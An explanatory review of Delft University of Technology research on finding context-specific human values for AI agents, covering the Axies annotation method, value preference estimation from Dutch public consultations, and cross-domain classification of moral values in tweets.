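# Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and Enrico Liscio's research on context-specific values for AI agents

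## Which values an AI agent should align with

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, Enrico Liscio, Catholijn Jonker and Pradeep Murukannaiah are researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. With colleagues, they study how to identify which human values matter in a given setting and how much each person cares about each one, so that an AI agent (software that acts on people's behalf) can act in line with those values.

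Much research on this problem takes a list of values as given and studies how an agent could learn people's priorities among them or act on those priorities. *What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) addresses the earlier question of which values belong on the list. A mistake in the list affects every later step. For example, an agent that has learned exactly how a household ranks hedonism against tradition still knows very little about whether that household would accept wind turbines on the horizon.

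### General values and context-specific values

In this work, a value is an abstract ideal, such as fairness or safety, that a person uses to justify opinions and actions. Two people who hold the same values may still disagree about a decision because they have different value preferences, meaning that they rank those values differently by importance.

Psychologists have proposed lists of general values meant to apply in all settings. The Delft group uses Shalom Schwartz's list for comparison. Its ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbours such as conformity and tradition rest on similar motives and opposites such as conformity and self-direction conflict.

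Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, offers a shorter list that covers only moral concerns. It pairs five virtues with their opposing vices: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Researchers have labelled about 35,000 tweets with these categories, which helps explain why studies on detecting values in text, including the Delft group's, use the theory so often.

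General lists have advantages. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call Schwartz's theory a good starting point for building values into AI systems, partly because it has worldwide empirical support and partly because Schwartz treated values as a system in which some support each other and others conflict. A researcher who uses the same ten values in a survey about energy and a survey about health can compare the answers, which is hard with two purpose-built lists. General values also help explain broad tendencies, such as openness to immigration or political activism. The wording of Schwartz's values has been refined over years, and in the Delft group's own tests, laypeople found them at least as clear as the new ones.

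The list is hard to use for making decisions. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a polluting factory, which one person defends because it brings jobs and prosperity to the community and another opposes because the pollution harms it. Both argue from transcendence, the concern for others that benevolence and universalism share. A policy-maker who knew only that a citizen ranked this concern first could not tell whether that citizen supported the factory.

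In their 2022 paper, Liscio and colleagues propose context-specific values instead. A context-specific value applies to a particular setting and is defined for that setting. When people share information on social media, for example, privacy applies but physical health probably does not, though it would if the context were the health effects of using computers. Privacy still has to be defined, because it can mean freedom from intrusion into one's solitude or control over who collects, processes and passes on one's information. For social media, Liscio and colleagues use the second meaning.

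Preferences shift with context too. Someone may generally value freedom above safety but reverse that order during a pandemic. An agent that relied on the general order in the spring of 2020 would have misjudged that person's priorities.

Liscio and colleagues' main practical example comes from energy policy. A planner could ask residents to choose between security and self-direction, or between landscape preservation and energy independence. The researchers conjecture that residents would find the second choice easier and that decision-makers would learn more from it. This is plausible, but they did not have laypeople make both choices side by side. Instead, policy experts rated how useful each value would be for a decision, and crowd workers judged how clear the values were and matched them to written opinions.

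A context includes the stakeholder group as well as the topic. A list of values that annotators draw from residents' opinions on Covid-19 measures may not suit healthcare providers, because the researchers treat them as a different stakeholder group. The researchers assume that someone has already decided where one context ends and another begins.

### The steps of value inference

Value inference is the task of finding the relevant values and working out people's preferences among them. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divide it into identification, estimation and aggregation. Identification produces the list of values for a context, estimation works out how each person ranks them, and aggregation combines the individual rankings into one for the group.

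In this framework, recognising values in text is part of estimating people's values, because people reveal them in the reasons they give. The estimates are based on behaviour, which includes both what people choose and how they justify it. The researchers distrust direct questionnaires because the answers tend to be incomplete and hypothetical. Choices alone are not enough either, since several rankings of values could explain the same choice. For example, a household may install solar panels for the climate, for the savings, for both or for neither.

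Siebert and Liscio's joint papers stop before aggregating individuals' value rankings, a step that requires a further ethical decision. A planner can choose the consensus ranking closest to the majority, or the one that minimizes the distance to the individual furthest from it. Tzeng and Dignum call this a normative and social choice problem, "not merely an optimization problem".

The steps also depend on one another, as an imagined case in the 2023 paper shows. Policy-makers consult the public on Covid-19 rules, and the system infers a value ranking for a participant called Amber that differs noticeably from society's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, or the system may have misinterpreted what she did or wrote. She may also dispute that she differs from society, in which case the aggregation needs to be rechecked. Her agent can ask her, for instance, why she voted for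 a particular proposal. It may then turn out that she simply disagrees with most people. Liscio and colleagues use the case to argue that people have to take part throughout, because software working only from behavioural data could not tell these explanations apart.

In the 2023 paper, the next stage is operationalization, which means putting the rankings to use. Value preferences are useful to policy-makers because they tend to outlast any single decision. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) give the example of solar panel subsidies in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*: an official who knows how citizens weigh sustainability against economic efficiency can use that knowledge for the current scheme and for similar ones later.

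A value list has other uses. An agent can ask its user whether she values mental health more than conformity in a particular context, then use her ranking to choose the set of norms (rules of behaviour) that best promotes her values. It can also explain a decision by telling her that it assumed she values fairness more than regional benefits, so that she can correct it if it is wrong. An auditor can translate the values into limits on the agent's inputs and outputs, then check whether the agent stays within them.

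### Who wrote what

Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah co-wrote all six main papers in this line of work, and Siebert co-wrote four. Siebert's four include the 2021 conference paper and 2022 journal paper on Axies, the group's method for listing values for one context. The other two are on ranking. He is the first author of the earlier one, *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), and he and Liscio contributed equally to its extension, posted in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. Siebert did not co-write *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, the 2022 paper on recognising values in text, or the 2023 paper presenting a framework for value inference.

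Siebert's wider research concerns practical methods for keeping AI under meaningful human control, and one of its aims is to elicit people's values, according to TU Delft's profile *Luciano Cavalcante Siebert*. Siebert and colleagues also link values to human control at the end of the 2022 ranking paper, where they argue that openly tracing a person's inferred values to the reasons she gave helps her assert those values.

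### Whether the group defines "value alignment"

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers on value alignment in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in March 2026. They criticize researchers for defining the term in conflicting ways, often shallowly, and sometimes not at all. They name "Siebert et al. 2022" as one of three papers without a definition, which in their view leaves it unclear how those researchers understood the problem and how their work relates to it.

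The 2022 ranking paper is the only work in the review's bibliography that fits that label. (Siebert also co-wrote another of the three, by Peschl and colleagues, on aligning AI with human norms.) The complaint is correct. Siebert and colleagues never define value alignment, though they list it among their keywords, write that agents need to estimate people's value preferences to pursue it, and mention verifying it as a task for responsible AI.

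They formally define a value system as a set of values and one person's ranking of that set, and they define the ranking mathematically. They limit the paper to one question, how to estimate value preferences in a participatory system. They don't say what they would count as an aligned agent, but none of their results depends on that definition.

The charge looks a little odd under the reviewers' own rules. To enter the review, a paper had to define value alignment at least indirectly, and proposing a method for achieving it counted as an indirect definition. If the ranking paper was among the 172, the reviewers must have found an indirect definition in it. McKinlay and colleagues themselves define value alignment broadly, as a continuing process in which people and AI agents work out how to express abstract values and put them into practice in many different settings. They must do this despite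 their cognitive limits and the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. By that definition, the ranking paper deals with expressing values and leaves implementing them in an agent's behaviour to others.

In the 2024 extension, Liscio and colleagues describe estimating value preferences as part of descriptive ethics, which tries to identify the principles that guide people. They contrast it with normative theories such as utilitarianism, which prescribe how people ought to behave. The "should" in the title of the 2022 journal paper therefore concerns which values are relevant to a decision, and leaves open which of them are good. If the residents who answer a consultation don't care about the next village, an accurate list of their values will leave out concern for it. Tzeng and Dignum describe deciding whose values an AI system should put first as still an open challenge.

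### Where the data come from, and how the group measures success

The group drew on Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), an online form of public consultation, for both Axies and the ranking work. The organisers present a fixed set of policy options and explain their consequences. Participants then recommend options within constraints like those the government faces. They may explain their choices in writing, and the researchers call each explanation a motivation. The format suits value inference because it collects people's choices along with their reasons for them.

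The experiments repeatedly use two Dutch PVEs from the spring of 2020. In one, about 30,000 people said how the government should relax its Covid-19 measures. In the other, 1,376 people said what they found important for future energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a northern municipality where earlier sustainable-energy projects had met public resistance. Each participant in the energy consultation had 100 points to divide among six options, which the organisers had developed with 45 citizens.

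| Option in the energy consultation | Average points |
|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 |
| Inhabitants do it themselves | 21.72 |
| The market determines what happens | 9.39 |
| Large-scale generation in a small number of places | 15.01 |
| Storage, making the municipality the country's "battery" | 12.96 |
| Become a major energy supplier for the Netherlands | 4.71 |

The averages add up to about 93 instead of 100, and Siebert and colleagues do not explain the gap. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one motivation, and together they wrote 3,229. The other 500, more than a third, only assigned points.

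In the experiments, annotators read texts and label them with the values they express. Because two annotators will sometimes agree by chance, researchers measure agreement with kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the 2022 ranking study, two evaluators gave the same answer in 122 of 269 comparisons, or 45%, for a kappa of 0.247, which by convention counts as "fair". A value classifier is a language model that learns from annotators' labels to label new texts. Its F1-score, from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The micro version gives more weight to common labels, and the macro version counts every label equally. In active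 learning, an algorithm reduces the annotators' work by choosing which items they should label next, often those about which the classifier is least certain.

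## How Axies finds the values of a context, and how it was tested

Axies, named after the Greek word for values, is a procedure for drawing up a list of context-specific values from a large collection of written opinions. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Axies*. Because people find it hard to think about values in the abstract, annotators read one opinion at a time and ask which value lies behind it. Software picks the opinions and suggests which values to compare, while people name, define and merge the values.

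### Collecting the opinions

The opinions can come from forums, tweets or a consultation, as long as they express values explicitly or implicitly. The Delft group used motivations from the two Dutch consultations of 2020. The Covid consultation ran from 29 April to 6 May, during a partial lockdown, when the government had several plans for lifting measures and wanted citizens' views. One participant wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again because loneliness and isolation were "a bigger killer than Corona". Another wanted to lift all restrictions for immune people, since someone had to keep the economy going.

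After removing entries that contained only punctuation or filler words, the researchers had 59,461 Covid opinions and 3,221 energy opinions. They worked from machine translations because some annotators were not fluent in Dutch. Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), prints the finished lists in full. The keywords for landscape preservation include "Billiard towel with holes", an odd phrase left by the translation.

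### Exploring alone

Each annotator first works alone. Nobody can read 59,461 opinions in an afternoon, so the software tries to show each person a small but varied selection. It uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a word or sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine distance between two vectors $x$ and $y$ measures how different they are:

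$$1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

It is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

Values get vectors too. When an annotator notes a value $v$, she gives it a name $n_v$ and a set of keywords $K_v$. The software adds the vectors of the name and the keywords and scales the result to length 1:

$$M(v) = \frac{M(n_v) + \sum_{k \in K_v} M(k)}{\lVert M(n_v) + \sum_{k \in K_v} M(k) \rVert}$$

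The software chooses the first opinion at random. After that, it shows an annotator the unread opinion that is farthest from the opinions anyone in the group has already seen and the values that this annotator has already noted, a method known as farthest-first traversal. An opinion's distance is its smallest cosine distance to any of those opinions or values. Because the whole group shares one run of the algorithm, the annotators see mostly different opinions.

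In an invented example with four opinions, the annotator reads opinion A, about a lonely grandmother. B is 0.2 from A, C is 0.6 and D is 0.7, so D, the farthest, would come next. But reading A prompts her to note the value "mental health", and D, a remark about stressed students, is very close to that value.

| Opinion | Distance from A | Distance from the new value | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
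| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The software now shows her C, because her list already covers what D is about.

This method favours variety over frequency, which makes sense when the aim is to find out which values exist. But it also tends to pick out off-topic remarks and garbled translations, because they lie far from everything else. The results also depend on how much the annotators read. If each spent half a minute on an opinion, a group of three would read about 420 in 70 minutes, which is 13% of the energy collection but less than 1% of the Covid one.

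After each opinion, the annotator can add a value, change the name or keywords of an existing one, or move on. The value doesn't have to appear in the text. When she types a name, the software suggests five related words as keywords, using a separate model trained to keep synonyms close together and opposites apart.

She decides when to stop. The researchers advise continuing until she has read several new opinions in a row without changing her list. To help her judge this, a chart shows a bar for every opinion she has read, coloured by what she did after reading it. She can also call up unread opinions close to a particular value to sharpen its definition.

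### Merging the lists

The annotators then meet and pool their values. One group had 40 energy values, or 780 possible pairs, so the software shows the pair with the most similar vectors first. Whoever noted each value explains it to the others and can retrieve the opinions that prompted it. The group merges the two values if they mean the same thing, updates a name or some keywords if the values differ but the wording makes the difference unclear, or leaves both unchanged. The software does not show a pair again once the group has left it unchanged.

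The group also decides when this phase ends. It then checks each value against five of the six features that Schwartz considers typical of values. Axies drops the sixth, that values transcend contexts, because it looks for values specific to a context. Finally, the annotators write a defining goal for each value, meaning what someone who holds it wants in that context. The goal for economic prosperity on one Covid list is "Being able to pay and afford what you need."

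The pairing did not work especially well. In *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values* (2021), a short paper on the web application behind Axies, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (without Siebert) report that annotators often left the suggested pairs unchanged and sometimes chose pairs by hand. They suggest limiting the influence of keywords on a value's vector. This might help because, under the formula, the name of a value with many keywords makes up only a small part of its vector. The Covid value "control", for example, ended up with more than 20 keywords, including "app", "difficult" and "sly".

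### The four lists

Six annotators tested Axies in two groups of three. Four were graduate students and two were postdoctoral researchers, and all worked on topics related to values. Each group had two computer scientists and one member with a background in technology and policy. Everyone explored both collections, spending about 70 minutes on each.

| List | Values before merging | Values after merging | Minutes spent merging | Examples |
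|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid, group 1 | 35 | 11 | 105 | Economic prosperity, nuclear family, feasibility |
| Covid, group 2 | 32 | 9 | 115 | Mental health, economic security, acceptance of misbehavior |
| Energy, group 1 | 40 | 14 | 110 | Landscape preservation, energy independence, distrust |
| Energy, group 2 | 37 | 13 | 120 | Technical reliability, free market economy, inevitability |

Each list therefore took about nine hours of people's time, which is not much for a public consultation. Annotators differed widely in how finely they divided the subject. In the second group, one found 6 values in the energy opinions and another found 19.

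Some entries are hard to recognise as abstract ideals. The second group defined "inevitability" as the realization that people must act even against their own preferences, which is a belief about the situation. The defining goal of "acceptance of misbehavior" is to accept that people might not follow the rules. Both entries passed the final check against Schwartz's features.

### Do the values fit their context?

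Two graduate students in technology and policy, who knew both consultations but had not drawn up the lists, acted as policy experts. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help them make policy on Covid, and then on energy.

The researchers compared two sets of ratings at a time using Cliff's delta, which is the share of pairs in which the rating from the first set is higher minus the share in which the rating from the second is higher. It runs from −1 to 1, and values above 0.474 or below −0.474 count as large. In 2021, the Covid values scored higher for Covid policy than for energy policy, with a delta of 0.88. The energy values scored higher for energy policy, and their delta of −0.82 is negative because the ratings for Covid policy came first in both comparisons.

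These large effects are unsurprising. The experts didn't know which list a value came from, but they saw its keywords and defining goal, which often name the topic. For example, one Covid value is about protection from the health effects of the coronavirus, and it would not be expected to help with wind turbines.

Schwartz's ten values are a fairer comparison, because they weren't written for a different topic. Liscio and colleagues added them in the 2022 journal paper, and the same two experts rated everything again. The Covid values scored higher than Schwartz's for Covid policy, with a delta of 0.66, and the energy values scored higher than Schwartz's for energy policy, with a delta of 0.92, according to figures reprinted in Liscio's thesis. The Covid result only just reached statistical significance. For energy policy, Schwartz's values scored about the same as the Covid values (a delta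 of 0.07). That supports the group's basic argument that a general list gives little information about a narrow subject.

Two experts' judgement is a weak basis for this, though. Their agreement, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 in 2021 after they had discussed their differences, but only 0.74 in 2022. The thesis splits the 2022 figure into 0.76 for the Axies values and 0.51 for Schwartz's, so the experts agreed less about the list used as the benchmark.

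The experts' ratings of single values also shifted between the two rounds. In 2021, care and representation scored below 3 for their own contexts. In 2022, representation, control, technological innovation and equal opportunities did, but care did not. The result for control is especially puzzling because its defining goal is to have and respect rules that stop the disease from spreading, yet the experts rated it below 3 for Covid and above 3 for energy. The researchers reply that the low-scoring values are broadly worded and may need refinement. That may be right, but the ratings look too unstable to show which values need it. The difference between whole lists is more believable than the ratings of single values.

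### What laypeople made of the values

The other tests used crowd workers recruited online. The 2021 study had 52, and the 2022 extension brought the total to 72. Including the six annotators and two experts, there were 80 participants. Another 43 workers completed the task but failed the attention checks, one of which asked them to compare a value with itself.

Each worker saw one list and rated how clear its values were. Of the 47 Axies values, 38 averaged at least 4 out of 5. Only distrust fell below 3, perhaps because its name barely suggests its defining goal, that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf. The Covid values were not significantly less clear than Schwartz's, but the energy values were, with a large effect size (delta = −0.74). Liscio and colleagues attribute this to specialised ideas such as energy independence and to the more polished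 wording of Schwartz's list.

The workers then labelled opinions, a task closer to what an AI agent would need. The researchers drew 100 opinions at random from each collection, and three workers labelled each one with each list. Workers used the Axies values significantly more often than Schwartz's. For Covid, they attached each Axies value to about 20 opinions on average, and each Schwartz value to 11. The gap was smaller for energy, where the averages were 10.6 and 14.1 for the two Axies lists and 9.0 for Schwartz's. The Axies energy lists are also longer than Schwartz's, so some of the extra labels may reflect the wider choice.

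Annotators also agreed more when using the Axies values. The thesis gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, for every value. Of the 47 Axies values, 21 reached at least "fair" agreement, which starts at about 0.2. Schwartz's ten values, tested once on each topic, reached it in 2 of 20 cases. The published figures average 0.18 for the Axies Covid values and 0.06 for Schwartz's values on the same opinions. For energy, the averages are 0.19 and about 0.1.

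So Axies did better, but the typical Axies value still fell short of fair agreement. The researchers blame the difficulty of the task for untrained people and the rarity of some values, which makes kappa unreliable. The pattern across values suggests another explanation:

| Value | List | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape preservation | Energy, group 1 | 0.63 |
| Economic security | Covid, group 2 | 0.63 |
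| Mental health | Covid, group 2 | 0.51 |
| Equality | Covid, group 2 | 0.08 |
| Autonomy | Covid, group 2 | 0.01 |
| Autonomy | Covid, group 1 | −0.07 |

Workers agreed most on values that resemble topics, such as economic security, which is easy to attach to an opinion about bankrupt restaurants. They agreed no better than chance on autonomy, which is about as abstract as any value on Schwartz's list. Part of the advantage of context-specific values may therefore come from workers recognising what an opinion is about, which is easier than recognising why the writer holds it.

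The choice of opinions also favoured Axies, because the opinions came from the same collections used to produce the lists. The annotators had probably read few of the sampled Covid opinions, so remembering them is unlikely to explain much of the result. But the lists reflect the concerns and vocabulary of these particular consultations. The test was reasonable in that a list meant for a context ought to fit it. However, nobody checked whether the Covid values would do as well on other texts about the same lockdown, such as newspaper letters.

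In the labels for the energy opinions, the general values self-direction and universalism each matched several Axies values, while stimulation and tradition matched almost none. The researchers conclude that only a few general values matter in a narrow context, and that Axies divides these into more specific ones.

### Would another group find the same values?

Axies would be of limited use if its list of values depended on who took part. To compare the two groups' lists, the researchers counted an opinion as carrying a value if at least two of the three workers assigned to that opinion had chosen the value. For each pair of values, one from each list, they divided the number of opinions carrying both values by the number carrying either. Every value overlapped with at least one on the other list, so they concluded that no value was exclusive to one list.

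But they counted any overlap above zero. Two values that each apply to ten opinions would pass if they had one opinion in common, a similarity of 1/19, or about 0.05. Schwartz's values almost pass the same test. Each overlaps with at least one value on every Axies list, except conformity, which overlaps with none on one energy list. The test therefore shows little about whether two groups agree.

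The names and definitions are better evidence, and they are mixed. Both Covid lists include autonomy and some form of economic security, and both energy lists include community, support and the landscape. The researchers also match planning for rainy days with technical reliability, since both are about coping with unforeseen circumstances. However, only the first energy group listed distrust, with keywords such as "anti-market", and only the second listed a value that favors markets, free market economy. A resident who wanted to leave energy to private companies could express that far more easily through the second list. Sustainability appears by name only on the first.

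Liscio and colleagues did not expect identical lists, because the work involves judgement, and they see the merging discussions as a way to even out differences between annotators. They acknowledge that they could not test consistency statistically and that a better experiment is needed to do so. They also note that all their annotators and experts were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were aged 20 to 35. They intend Axies for people without design expertise, including citizens and policy-makers, but everyone who drew up a list already did research related to values.

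### What nobody has compared

The experiments evaluated the finished lists of values but did not test whether the software helped to produce them. No group read randomly chosen opinions or merged its values without suggestions, so the experiments don't show how much work farthest-first selection saves. In *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, a 2022 summary, Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah name a comparison with a fully manual version as future work, and the 2024 thesis still lists it as such. The researchers also did not compare Axies with another method of identifying values, because they knew of none with the same purpose.

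Axies also takes the context as given, and the researchers call defining one a significant challenge in itself. They suggest running Axies separately for two contexts and comparing the resulting lists of values to see how the contexts differ. They also suggest repeating the whole cycle with feedback between rounds, whereas their annotators went through it only once.

### Asking people directly, or changing the weights

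Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, find values by talking to people. For their 2025 paper *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, they worked on an app that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease and advises patients what to do. They first spoke with two patients and three healthcare professionals, and turned the dilemmas they heard about into three short scenarios. In a two-hour workshop, participants discussed how the app should behave in each scenario. The researchers then sorted what they said into ten values, including patient autonomy, fairness and pressure on healthcare.

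The participants found it hard to name values themselves, the same problem that led the Delft group to develop Axies. The facilitator put their stories into value terms and, where possible, checked the wording with them. In Axies, the people who wrote the opinions never see the list of values, so they can't check it. But the workshop was a pilot with three participants from the researchers' own institute, while Axies can draw on thousands of opinions. A consultation could combine the two methods by showing an Axies list to some of its participants and asking what is missing.

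Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, object that Axies cannot reason about value preferences. This is true, but the Delft group leaves that to a separate step. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a design, which they had not yet implemented, that takes a list of values as given and lets the weight of each value change with the context. When someone chooses a route, for example, each route gets a score for ecology and one for security. The system multiplies each score by the weight that person gives the value, then adds the results. The weights may differ between a business trip and a holiday.

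In their design, the scores are the same for everyone and in every context. The Delft group's platform paper gives an example where this could go wrong. Travelling by car is safer during a pandemic because it avoids crowds, while public transport is safer at other times because it has fewer accidents. A traveller may care about safety equally in both situations, so changing her weights would not capture the difference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list scores that vary with the context among their remaining challenges.

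## Recognising moral values in text from an unfamiliar domain

Once an agent has a list of values, it needs a value classifier to recognise them in what people write, but people express the same value differently from one subject to the next. In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) give the example of safety, which means seat belts and speed limits in discussions of driving but masks and social distancing in a pandemic. A classifier trained only on texts about driving has no basis to connect masks with safety. The same word can also suggest different values, so "taxes" may suggest authority on a libertarian blog and community on a socialist one.

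Labelling thousands of texts for every new subject is slow and expensive. Enrico Liscio, Alin Dondera, Andrei Geadău, Catholijn Jonker and Pradeep Murukannaiah measured how much of what a classifier learns from labelled subjects transfers to a new one. They kept one general list of moral values and varied the domain (a topic of discussion with its own dataset), whereas Axies varies the list. Training a classifier for a new Axies list would be harder, because both the labels and the vocabulary would be new.

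### Seven topics, one list

The data come from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which has 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, the MeToo movement, Hurricane Sandy, and hate speech and offensive language. At least three annotators read each tweet and labelled it with any of ten moral values (the virtues and vices of Moral Foundations Theory) or as "nonmoral". A label counted as correct if at least half of the tweet's annotators chose it. If no label reached half, the tweet counted as nonmoral.

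The researchers used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They treated each topic in turn as the new domain and the other six as the old ones, and trained the classifier in four ways. The table gives average F1-scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | New domain, micro | New domain, macro | Old domains, micro | Old domains, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old domains only | 64.8 | 45.1 | 73.4 | 66.1 |
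| New domain only | 73.1 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 30.7 |
| Old domains, then the new one | 74.2 | 54.2 | 66.2 | 54.9 |
| All seven together | 73.5 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 66.2 |
| None (always "nonmoral") | 46.0 | 5.6 | 45.9 | 5.9 |

Some knowledge carries over to a new domain. Without any training on that domain, the classifier scored well above the "nonmoral" baseline. Its macro score was also close to that of a classifier trained on the new domain alone, and higher on three of the seven topics, probably because a single topic offers few examples of some values. Only 17 of the Baltimore tweets are labelled authority, for example, compared with more than 1,500 in the other six datasets combined.

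Classifiers did best on a new domain when they were trained on the old domains first and then trained further on the new one, which is called fine-tuning. A classifier already trained on the old domains needed only 10% of the new dataset (about 500 labelled tweets) to match one trained on 90% of the new dataset alone. This is probably the study's most useful finding for public consultations, which are often small. The Delft group's classifier for the Dutch energy motivations, for example, had at most a few thousand texts to learn from.

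### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning made the classifier worse on the old domains, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Its average micro score there fell from 73.4 to 66.2, and its average macro score from 66.1 to 54.9. The loss varied with the new topic: fine-tuning on Black Lives Matter lowered the micro score by 2 points and the macro score by 7, while fine-tuning on the hate-speech tweets lowered them by 15 and 25. After fine-tuning, the classifier's most common error on the old domains was labelling moral tweets as nonmoral.

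Using less new data reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. With 10% of the new dataset, the classifier gained 7 micro and 6 macro points on the new domain and lost 4 and 7 on the old ones. Training on all seven datasets together avoided the problem, but it requires having all the data at once and retraining from scratch for each new topic. A team analysing a single consultation can accept the forgetting or keep a copy of the earlier classifier. Forgetting matters more for an agent that has to follow its user from one subject to another.

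### A high score that means very little

On the hate-speech dataset, the fine-tuned classifier reached a micro score of 92.2, its highest on any topic. Labelling every tweet "nonmoral" gives the same score, because annotators found very few moral values in these tweets. They labelled four tweets with fairness, five with purity and nine with care.

A classifier that always answers "nonmoral" gets a macro score of 8.7, the average of about 96 on that label and 0 on each of the ten moral values. None of the four training methods scored above 9.3. Someone who looked only at the micro score could deploy one of the trained classifiers believing that it recognises moral values, when it finds almost none.

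The dataset also distorts the averages in the table. Without it, the fine-tuned classifier's macro score on new domains would be about 62 instead of 54.2, and its micro score about 71 instead of 74.2.

### When an annotator agrees with the error

An F1-score counts the majority label as correct. Liscio and colleagues checked how often individual annotators had chosen the same label as the classifier when it was marked wrong. In every setting, at least one annotator agreed with more than half of the errors, so the researchers call most errors "not severe".

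This test is easy to pass, since most tweets had three or four annotators and agreement from any one of them was enough. An annotator can also make the same mistake as the classifier. The share of errors that no annotator agreed with was higher when the topic was unfamiliar. It was 19.7% for a classifier trained and tested on the same new domain, 40.2% for one trained on six domains and tested on a seventh, and 49.5% for one trained on a single domain and tested on the other six.

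The other errors reveal a problem with majority labels. Suppose three annotators read a tweet and one sees care, one fairness and one loyalty. All three think it expresses a moral value, but the corpus labels it nonmoral because no value has a majority. A classifier trained on that label learns to overlook the moral content that every annotator saw, and one that answers "care" is marked wrong. Liscio and colleagues warn that majority labels may perpetuate a "tyranny" of the majority, which they consider especially dangerous when the labels concern values. They suggest training on the full distribution of annotators' answers instead.

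They give two further warnings. The tweets are in English and about American topics, so the findings may not hold for other languages and cultures, and classifiers built on them could spread Western biases. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) gives this concern some support. Yao, Hwang and colleagues collected value judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that substituting one culture's data for another's shifted the estimates of what a community values. The second warning is that an authoritarian government could use value classifiers to identify and suppress liberal minorities, especially if the data include attributes such as gender or race.

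### Comparing what classifiers learn

F1-scores don't show why a classifier does well on one new topic and badly on another. In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), again without Siebert, developed Tomea, a method for comparing the words classifiers rely on in different domains. Tomea uses SHAP, a technique that estimates a word's influence by removing it from a sentence, alone and together with other words, and measuring how the prediction changes. Adding up these effects over a dataset shows how much the word affects the prediction of each value.

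For a given value $i$ and two domains that share $n$ words, let $a_w$ and $b_w$ be the standardised impacts of word $w$ in each domain. The distance between the domains for that value is

$$m_i = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{w=1}^{n}(a_w-b_w)^2}$$

and the overall distance combines all ten values:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} m_i^2}$$

The word lists behind these distances are easier to interpret. "Treason" has an impact of 2.6 on betrayal in the All Lives Matter tweets and 24.6 in the Black Lives Matter tweets. For subversion, "overthrow" and "mayhem" have a high impact in the first domain, and "encourage" and "defiance" in the second. The researchers conclude that All Lives Matter tweets treat subversion as bad, while Black Lives Matter tweets encourage it.

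The distances need careful interpretation because they depend both on how differently people use words and on how many words the two datasets share. The researchers divide by $n$ to reward domains that share many words. But if the typical difference per word stays the same, the square root grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so two domains with four times as many shared words get half the distance.

To compare Tomea with human judgement, the researchers recruited 159 crowd workers. For each question, workers saw the ten most influential words for one value in each of three domains and judged whether the first domain was more like the second or the third. Three workers answered each of the 1,050 questions. Their answers had a moderate average correlation of 0.4 with Tomea's distances, but the correlation ranged from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05, or essentially none, for purity.

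The overall distances correlated more strongly, at −0.79, with how well a classifier for one domain scored on another. Scores tended to be higher when the distance was smaller. This did not test whether distance predicts performance on an unfamiliar topic, because each classifier had trained on the other six domains before its final training on its own. The correlation may mainly show that a classifier forgets less about domains that resemble its latest one. Tomea also needs a classifier trained on each domain, so a team would have to label some of the new texts before it could measure the distance.

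### Large language models

The BERT scores are now mostly of historical interest, because researchers can describe the values to a large language model in a prompt and ask which ones a text expresses, without training it on labelled examples. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence about why this works. In it, researchers at the University of Southern California examined 14 models and found that their internal representations separate the moral foundations much as people do, a pattern that emerges from general training on text.

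*Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments* (Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert, 2025) describes an early test at Delft, in which GPT-3.5-turbo received arguments from a collection of 5,270, nearly all of them from the United States, and a list of up to 54 values. The model performed almost as well as a fine-tuned BERT classifier. Adding examples to the prompt helped, but asking the model to reason step by step did not, possibly because the sample reasoning, which a language model had written, was poor.

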